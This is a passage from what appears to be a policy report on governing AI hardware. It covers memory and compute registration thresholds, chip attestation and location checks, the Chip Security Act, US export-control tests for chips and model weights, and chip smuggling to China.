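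MIRI has since added a limit on memory, again for reasons related to training. Rahman, who works there, found that under limits on speed alone, a developer could spread a large training run over many clusters that are each too slow to require registration. Rahman therefore recommends that governments also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type used in data-center accelerators. MIRI's Technical Governance Team had already announced this change to the draft in April, in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

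The table applies these limits to three machines that can hold K3. The last column shows a broader rule that MIRI has not proposed.

| Machine | Memory | Speed in H100s | More than 16 H100s? | More than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory? | More than 1,280 GB of any memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight accelerators (DGX B300) | 2,304 GB | about 18 | yes | yes | yes |
| Four Mac Studios (previous generation) | 2,048 GB | 0.1 | no | no | yes |
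| Ordinary server, two processors | 2,304 GB | well under 1 | no | no | yes |

The server with eight accelerators exceeds both of MIRI's limits. Its speed in the table is an estimate based on Rahman's figures for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, whose chips are about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Rahman expects the memory limit to exempt single AI servers, but uses the example of a server with 640 GB, the memory of eight H100s. A company that bought one current server would have to register it.

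Whether the draft covers the Macs depends on which memory counts. Its new text refers to "accelerator memory", while MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory. Since each Mac has a single pool of memory, a regulator could argue that all 2,048 GB is accelerator memory. Neither version covers the ordinary server, because it has no accelerator.

### How many ordinary servers would a memory limit catch?

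A limit on memory of any kind would cover all three machines, along with many database servers and other computers that have nothing to do with AI. If 50 million servers are in use worldwide and 1 percent of them have more than 1,280 GB, the register would contain 500,000 machines. Both figures are assumptions, and the true number could easily be ten times smaller or several times larger. Either way, inspectors would find nearly all the registered servers doing ordinary work. They would also have to keep track of memory modules, because an owner can add more to a server after registering it.

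Such a register would still miss some copies of K3. Governments would have to lower the limit to around 700 GB to cover machines like the 768 GB one that ran a 2-bit version, and no useful limit would cover the laptop that streamed K3 from its drive. As smaller models improve, governments would have to lower the limit again or accept that it no longer covers machines that can run models with dangerous abilities.

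Scher and colleagues expect limits on speed to have the same problem. They estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, which would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think trying would be morally undesirable. Partly for this reason, they also want to restrict research into better training methods, which is a far more drastic measure than a register.

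### Is training compute still a good proxy?

The laws' thresholds rest on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more capable, and therefore potentially more dangerous. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and argues that it is becoming less reliable as capable models get smaller, easier to hide and more often open-weight. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language performance halves every 8.4 months (plausible range 5 to 13 months). At that rate, matching a model that required 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take about a seventh as much computation two years later, which is below the EU's threshold.

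Some capable models have been below that threshold from the start. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Kembery notes that developers of models below the threshold largely judge for themselves whether a release is safe, unless the EU's scientific panel intervenes.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. Reasoning models have strengthened this argument, because a model such as Qwen 3.8 27B scores much higher when it reasons at length, even though its training compute is the same.

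Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lawmakers cannot adjust a single threshold to keep up with both the frontier, which requires raising it, and efficiency gains, which require lowering it.

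Compute thresholds can be defended even if training compute tracks a model's abilities only roughly. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable measure for now. Kembery gives two arguments for it. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so regulators can concentrate on those companies and leave everyone else alone. The companies also know roughly how much compute they will use before they begin, whereas nobody can fully test a model's abilities until it exists.

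California's law takes these practical advantages into account. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. A compute threshold does reasonably well on the first criterion but less well on the second, because outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute.

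The defenders are probably right that training compute still identifies most of the companies that create new abilities. Open-weight and small models have generally trailed the largest closed models by months, so a government that watches the few biggest developers should get some warning of what will spread later. The EU can also designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold, which answers part of Kembery's objection.

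The critics have the stronger case once a model has spread. A developer can comply fully with any of these laws and then publish the model's weights, after which a government can't determine who has a copy from the amount of computation used in training. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need additional legislation.

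## What can hardware attestation prove, and on which chips?

A government could try to get information from the chips rather than rely on companies' reports. The main technique is remote attestation, which uses a signed report to let a distant party check a machine's software. Google uses it to check its customers' Gemini servers.

### How attestation works

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key never leaves the chip, so only that chip can produce its signature, and anyone with the certificate can check it.

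When the machine starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. Measuring a file means calculating its fingerprint, a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes.

The distant party then requests a report and sends a random number with the request. The chip signs the fingerprints together with that number, so nobody can reuse an old report. The distant party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of expected values. If they match, it can release something the machine needs, such as the key that decrypts a closed-weight model. A customer who had altered the software would not get the key and so could not decrypt the weights.

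NVIDIA offers attestation as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-center chips. As NVIDIA describes it, a program on the customer's server collects signed measurements from each GPU. An NVIDIA service compares them with reference values that the company generates when it builds the chip's firmware (the low-level code that operates the chip), and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on request. Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can only monitor, not attest, older Hopper chips such as the H100. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the hardware, since Google runs Gemini on attested servers with H200s, which are also Hopper chips.

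### What a pass leaves open

A pass from Fleet Intelligence means that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unmodified. It doesn't show what the GPU is running, because the firmware is the same for Kimi K3 as for a weather forecast. The service also records how busy the GPU is and how much power it draws, but neither measurement identifies the model.

Attestation can also cover the model, but only if the operator makes the measured software include the program that loads the weights and the fingerprint of the weights it will accept. A company could use this to prove to a customer that it is running the model it advertised.

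Attestation reports cannot prove that no other machine is running the same weights. Suppose a company has 100 servers and all of them pass attestation. If an employee has copied the weights to a 101st server, the 100 reports are still correct, and the regulator learns nothing about the copy. To rule it out, the regulator would need a complete list of the company's machines from a source other than the reports.

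A report also may not show what happens after the measurement if the approved software can load other programs. The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip, because anyone who extracted it could sign false reports on another computer.

### Phones, PCs and embedded computers

Most current chips have some form of hardware security, but the reports go to different people and serve different purposes.

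| Chips | Who normally checks them | What the check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center GPU (Blackwell) | the operator, NVIDIA or a model's developer | genuine chip and firmware; the model only if the operator includes it |
| Server processor (current AMD or Intel) | a cloud customer or software supplier | which protected virtual machine started |
| Phone | the phone's maker and companies that offer apps | genuine phone, unmodified system or app |
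| PC with a security chip | the owner's IT department | which system software started |
| Embedded module | the product's manufacturer | that the software has an approved signature |

Many edge devices have secure boot, which is simpler than attestation. The device refuses to run firmware without the right signature, but it doesn't have to report what it is running to anyone. A carmaker can use secure boot to prevent strangers from replacing a car's software. It would probably stop an intruder, but not the carmaker, from installing a language model.

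On a PC, secure start-up checks the operating system, but the owner can then run any program, including one that runs language models. Phones are stricter about apps, but an app containing a language model can be legitimate. None of these systems reports AI use to a regulator. A law could require makers to send the existing reports to a government office, but those reports would confirm that phones are genuine without showing whether they run language models.

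Nobody can add a hardware key to a chip after it has left the factory. The owner of an old machine could store a key in software, but could then copy it to a second machine, which could send the same reports. NVIDIA's V100, the chip in Puri's study of malicious campaigns, dates from 2017, before NVIDIA offered attestation on its GPUs, so secondhand V100s will stay outside any scheme that depends on attestation.

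### Locating a chip by signal delay

Attestation identifies a chip but does not show where it is. For that, a trusted server at a known place can send the chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

*distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light covers 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. In optical fiber, light travels at about 200,000 km per second, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would use the larger figure, because part of the route might be a radio link, which is faster than fiber.

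Cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. For example, Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, or 45 over fiber. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Beijing. Without the signature, any computer in Singapore could answer on the chip's behalf.

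*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, considers network delay the most promising basis for location checks. It found that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap. GPS is far more precise, but IAPS considers delay harder to fake. *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, an Outlook Business article relaying a Reuters report, describes how NVIDIA combines attestation data with network delay to estimate which country a chip is in.

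NVIDIA's location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Beijing, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait. It is also far too coarse to identify a building.

An isolated machine cannot respond to an attestation request, so the only evidence attestation can provide is a missing response. But a chip may also fail to respond because it is broken, switched off or still in a warehouse, or because its owner has permission to keep it offline. A missing response is also informative only if someone expected one. The four Mac Studios that ran K3 were never part of an attestation scheme, so no regulator would notice that they hadn't responded.

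### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It assesses how well location checks could help the United States enforce its export controls on AI chips. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

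The study covers five kinds of methods. Inspectors can visit the chips, have the owner mail them in or look at them by video. Companies can also use inventory software, or locate chips by satellite, network connections or signal delay. CSET judged whether each method was verifiable by others, accurate, secure against cheating and repeatable by inspectors. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

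CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar in any of them. This is plausible, since a server can query thousands of chips automatically while an inspector has to travel to each site. Such a consistent result is unlikely to depend on one favorable assumption, but CSET still had to make assumptions about smugglers, and Feldgoise says nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

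CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria. Inspections would still be useful for following up on suspicious results. Feldgoise says that using signal delay to check location has serious limitations, and expects location checks to provide leads and raise smugglers' costs but not to stop smuggling. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many smugglers the extra cost would deter.

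These checks address only chips that have left their approved locations. An accelerator still at its approved location would pass them all even if it were running a stolen model.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks for some exported chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the bill applies to products in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover high-performance AI chips and computers built with them. An ordinary server without accelerators is not in these categories. The bill also applies only to products sent to or moved within foreign countries, so a company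 in Ohio that bought an eight-accelerator server for its own office would not need a location check.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by voice vote on March 26, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a product has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic audits at the customer's site.

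Coverage of the bill often mentions a third option besides inspections and pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, calls it "company attestations". This presumably means that a company declares where its chips are, which is much weaker than a report signed by the chip. A ping, the strictest option, would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online.

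The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that the audit option lets customers keep using chips offline. The March text would also require Commerce to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding would therefore eventually have to be reported.

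Rehman, who has no legal experience, has two main objections. The first is that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so the owner might move chips before the auditors arrive. That seems a correct reading of the quoted text, although Commerce's rules could still require surprise visits. The second is that the deadlines are too long. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days, not a year, to introduce the first mechanisms. Stronger ones might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes, and the March text allows Commerce to require them but no longer obliges it to.

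### Is chip tracking feasible?

The chip industry has mainly objected that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. It also notes that working prototypes already exist on H100s.

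In private, NVIDIA seems to have been more confident. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, so the only source for this account is Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

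NVIDIA's later actions make it more believable. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Bloomberg described the plan as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). NVIDIA has not given a start date (Voltgrid News), and the requirement does not cover companies that buy servers for their own use.

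The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak for recent data-center chips. However, those 100,000 GPUs mostly belong to cooperative customers, so they are little evidence of how well the system would work against smugglers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the better objection that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore may be serving an American company's customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and the signal delay is the same in both cases.

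### The defense bill of December 2026

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export measures to the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the US and China. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

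*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one the plan needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the text. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released that text, and it may differ from the committee's version. Under the March deadlines, the first location checks could start as late as December 2027.

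### Chips that enforce rules

Some researchers want chips to block forbidden work as well as report their own status. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would take a similar approach by requiring a license to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, but they do not cover computers on a company's own premises.

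A meter that counts a chip's arithmetic operations is still at the research stage. One design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors to an H100's 80 billion, an increase of half a percent. The H100 already has counters that record operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating. Ansari cites an estimate that a full system would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely.

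A meter would do little to stop a hidden copy of K3 if governments set the allowance to limit training, because running the model for one person takes little arithmetic. An expiring license would work better, because the chip would stop when the license ran out, however little arithmetic it had done. On an isolated machine, somebody would have to bring in each new license by hand, and the chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

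*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a more general system. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator and check its work against rules that approved parties could update. A secure enclosure around it would show signs of tampering or, in a stricter version, permanently disable the accelerator in response. The design would be open source so that buyers could check it for backdoors. That would matter commercially because NVIDIA assures customers that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors (PC Guide, *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*).

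There are four ways to add such guarantees:

- Building them into the chip or its circuit board gives the best security, but manufacturers cannot do this to accelerators they have already sold.
- A separate part, such as a modified network card, could go into existing servers, but an attacker could remove it more easily.
- New firmware could make existing chips require regular authorization. It would need the chip designer's help, and physical attacks might defeat it.
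- Software on the server's main processor is the quickest to deploy and relies on whatever security the hardware already has.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantees would displace older ones from frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If one started now, that would be between 2030 and 2034. But a chip too old for frontier development can still run a finished model. Secondhand buyers of H100s retired from training could run K3 on them for years without any guarantee processor.

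More direct forms of control are at an even earlier stage. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) describe circuits that could slow AI work on a GPU by up to 80 percent, but they tested the circuits only in a simulation of a data-center chip.

### Would enforcement reach edge chips?

Petrie and Aarne designed their system for accelerators in large data centers. An office server with eight new accelerators would get the same protections because it contains the same chips, but four Macs or an ordinary server with 2.3 TB of memory would not.

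Governments could extend the idea to general-purpose processors, but the chip would then have to distinguish a language model from other programs. According to Ansari's review, the best classifiers identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. At that accuracy, a check of 500,000 large-memory servers would misclassify about 25,000 of them. Generating text for one person would probably be harder to detect than training because it leaves fewer signs.

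Phones would be the easiest edge devices to control. Apple already decides which apps an iPhone will run, so it would need no new hardware to block apps that run large models. But phones do not have enough memory to run K3 anyway.

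## Which chips and weights do export controls cover?

Export controls are the main legal restriction on AI hardware today. A company needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export certain products from the United States, and anyone transferring those products between or within foreign countries often needs one too. The controls do not cover use within the United States, so an American company can buy an accelerator from an American dealer without an export license.

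BIS lists AI chips in category 3A090. The 2022 version covered only chips with fast links to other chips, so NVIDIA designed chips with slower links for China. In a rule in the Federal Register (2023), BIS replaced that definition with two simpler paragraphs based on how fast a chip does arithmetic, regardless of its links.

### How the rule measures a chip

The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It starts from a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

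*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length*

The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as two operations. TPP is therefore the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Exporters must use the theoretical maximum speed without "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros that often doubles the advertised figure.

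The other measure is performance density:

*performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic in square millimeters*

This makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling many small, efficient chips in place of one large one. The two measures combine as follows:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
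| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips in paragraph b need a license for export to groups of countries that include China and Russia. The written rules require a license to export chips in paragraph a to any country, but that requirement comes largely from a January 2025 rule that the Commerce Department has chosen not to enforce.

Chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" face looser controls. They fall outside the category if their TPP is below 4,800. For faster chips, which are in the category, exporters can use special exceptions, one of which lets them notify BIS in advance instead of applying for an ordinary license.

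Chip factories face a stricter version of the test because a customer could lie to them about what a chip is for. When a factory or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in paragraph a and is meant for data centers. It can overcome this presumption, for example, with a statement from an approved designer or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

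### Six machines

The table applies the test to six machines. The TPP figures are approximate and come from advertised speeds, except those for the phone and the server, which are estimates.

| Machine | TPP of the main chip | Meant for data centers? | In 3A090? | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 accelerator | 15,840 | yes | yes | 80 GB |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 6,700 | no | yes, with exceptions | 32 GB |
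| Robotics module (Jetson Thor) | 4,100 | no | no | 128 GB |
| Mac Studio (previous generation) | 830 | no | no | 512 GB |
| Ordinary server, two AMD processors | 790 each | yes | no | 2,304 GB |
| Flagship phone | 400 | no | no | 12 GB |

The H100 is an easy case. It performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP more than three times the limit.

NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is half that, 1,676 trillion, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 6,700. That puts this gaming card in the same paragraph of the export control list as an H100, but its exporter can use the exceptions.

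The Jetson Thor reaches about 86 percent of the limit, and it is exempt because NVIDIA sells it for robots. If NVIDIA marketed the same chip for data centers, it would need a license for China. To get its performance density below 1.6, NVIDIA would have to spread the logic over nearly 2,600 square millimeters, about three times the largest chip that factories can normally make in one piece.

The estimate for the Mac generously counts all 26 trillion operations per second as 32-bit. The new M5 Ultra is faster, but it would need about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second to reach the 4,800 limit, more than eleven times the older Mac's speed. NVIDIA's DGX Station is also a desktop machine, but it is built around a data-center chip that is well above the limit.

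The server's processors are meant for data centers, so the exemption does not help them, but they are too slow to need it. A 128-core AMD processor that performs 256 8-bit operations per core in each cycle, at 3 billion cycles per second, manages about 98 trillion per second. The rule applies to each chip separately, so a second processor in the same server changes nothing. (Intel's server processors have extra circuits for this kind of arithmetic and come closer to the thresholds, so the result may not hold for every server.)

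The server is the only machine in the table that can hold Kimi K3, and its processors have about a twentieth of an H100's TPP. Memory capacity is not part of the test, so a license requirement, like MIRI's speed limit, is weak evidence of whether a machine can run a frontier model for one person.

### Gaming cards, then and now

The 2024 IAPS study *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* examined gaming hardware. The best gaming card at the time was NVIDIA's RTX 4090, with 24 GB of memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, but the models have changed far more than the cards. A 4-bit copy of Qwen 3.8 27B fits on either card. No export rule can affect the 4090s already abroad, and they have become much more useful since they were sold.

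A speed limit does little to restrict this use, as NVIDIA's response to the rule shows. In January 2025 it launched the RTX 5090 D for China, with an advertised speed of 2,375 trillion operations per second, compared with 3,352 for the original RTX 5090. That gives a TPP of 4,750, just under the limit. The card kept the original's 32 GB of memory and memory bandwidth, so it should have generated text for one person about as fast, though it would have taken longer to process long prompts.

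### The control on high-bandwidth memory

One part of 3A090 does concern memory. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory if it exceeds this limit:

*memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack > 2 GB per second per square millimeter*

A modern stack that delivers 1,000 GB per second from about 120 square millimeters has a bandwidth density above 8 GB per second per square millimeter. Each of the 16 memory chips on an RTX 5090 delivers 112 GB per second from a package of about 168 square millimeters, or a density of about 0.7. The modules in an ordinary server have a far lower density. A buyer in China can therefore fill a server with 2.3 TB of ordinary memory without coming near the limit.

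Paragraph c also excludes memory already packaged with a processor, if the package's main function is processing. A finished accelerator is instead subject to the tests in paragraphs a and b. Paragraph c mainly hinders Chinese companies that want to build their own accelerators and need to buy the memory separately.

### Weights

Controls on chips don't restrict the models themselves, but for a few months in 2025 the United States seemed set to control both. In January of that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, roughly the same threshold as in the state laws, and exempted published weights.

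Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. This withdrew the rule in practice but not in law, although law firms and journalists generally call it a withdrawal (for example, Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement a year later. Its report, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. Commerce said it had begun rescinding the rule, but GAO knew of no formal steps. A later administration might therefore be able to revive the control on model weights without writing a new one, if the rule has not been repealed by then.

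Commerce can also restrict a single company. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials had heard of a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block foreign nationals alone at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce sent a second letter allowing selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

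The letter was legally risky because it treated a customer's access to a model as an export. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the software stays where it is. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over such access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

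Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone a model's weights is probably a "release" of technology, but that answering a prompt is hard to describe as one because the user never sees the weights. Sending a closed model's weights to a foreign customer could therefore require a license if Commerce demanded one, or if the customer were a military intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia. But no general license requirement for weights is being enforced.

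Export controls may not cover published weights. US export rules exclude published technology and software, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that this exclusion reflects the constitutional protection of free access to information. The essay discusses whether Anthropic could use the exclusion for Fable, but the argument fits an open-weight model much better, since anyone can download one. The United States also has little to control with K3, because a Chinese company trained the model and published it worldwide.

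An export control on model weights would have limited effect on hidden copies. It might discourage a developer from installing a model on a customer's server abroad, and it would add a charge against someone who stole the weights, but it would not help anyone find a copy.

### Licenses for China

The US loosened its rules for selling accelerators to China at the start of 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA and AMD could sell certain chips there if they paid the US government a 25 percent fee. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into a rule. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse applications to export these chips, but it now considers them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second and the applicant meets other conditions.

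BIS gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The limits are only slightly above the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second. NVIDIA's B300, at 8,000 GB per second, exceeds the bandwidth limit. The new rule limits bandwidth, which matters for running models, but it still doesn't limit memory capacity. Two servers with eight H200s each can hold K3, so a Chinese company with a license for 16 chips could run it quickly and legally.

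The policy is still contested. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with China's president in September.

### Smuggling

Many chips reach China without a license. Tavenner cites an estimate from outside CSET that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips there in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum for the total. Researchers have to model the rest, and their estimates change a great deal depending on whether they assume that half of all smuggling goes undetected or nine tenths.

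Smuggling is easier because American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, so the chips may never pass through American territory. A chip may go from the designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

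BIS looks for diverted chips using trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to customers abroad. Feldgoise says that stopping all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to disrupt large rings. That aim is modest if the concern is single copies of a model. If the 450,000 smuggled chips were all H100s, and each copy of K3 used 24 of them, they could run almost 19,000 copies. Stopping 99 percent of the chips would be a success by the usual standards, but the rest could still run 187 copies.

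Warner's bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people to report smugglers. A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, or $2 million to $6 million from a $20 million fine. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. The fines would cover the program's costs. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, but it still needed to pass the House.

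The program could work well, because a large smuggling operation involves many people and any of them could become rich by reporting it. But an employee who noticed K3 running on a server in an American office would get no reward, because the server has not crossed a border.

### Two more bills

Congress may soon tighten the rules again. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in decisions about AI chip sales to China and other "countries of concern", and temporarily block sales of the most advanced chips. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

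Committees in both chambers have worked on the bills and on the Chip Security Act, which includes location checks. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a republished news report from July, says the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with significant support from both parties, despite opposition from the technology industry. The version of the AI Overwatch Act prepared for the Senate's defense bill shortened the ban on chips like NVIDIA's Blackwells from two years to 18 months. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported the same day that the act had been included.

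Neither bill is law yet, and both now depend on the same defense bill as the Chip Security Act. Faisal reports that the ban would last at least 18 months and that Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200. Lawmakers presumably have data-center chips in mind, but if the ban defines chips by the Blackwell family name, it would also cover the RTX 5090 in gaming PCs and the Jetson Thor in robots.

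### Chips made in China

American export licenses have little direct effect on a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells inside China. The United States can only make such chips harder to produce, through controls on high-bandwidth memory and manufacturing equipment, and harder to sell abroad. The MATCH Act is an example of the first approach. BIS took the second in May 2025, when it published guidance on China's advanced chips alongside its announcement about the diffusion rule. According to Akin Gump, the guidance applies General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in products they know were involved in an export violation. If a factory used American technology illegally to make a chip, a company in a third country could break US law by using it.

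That may deter a bank in Singapore from buying Huawei accelerators, but it will hardly deter a buyer in China. A Chinese buyer who only wants to run K3 privately can use an ordinary server and doesn't need a Chinese accelerator.

### What the controls are for

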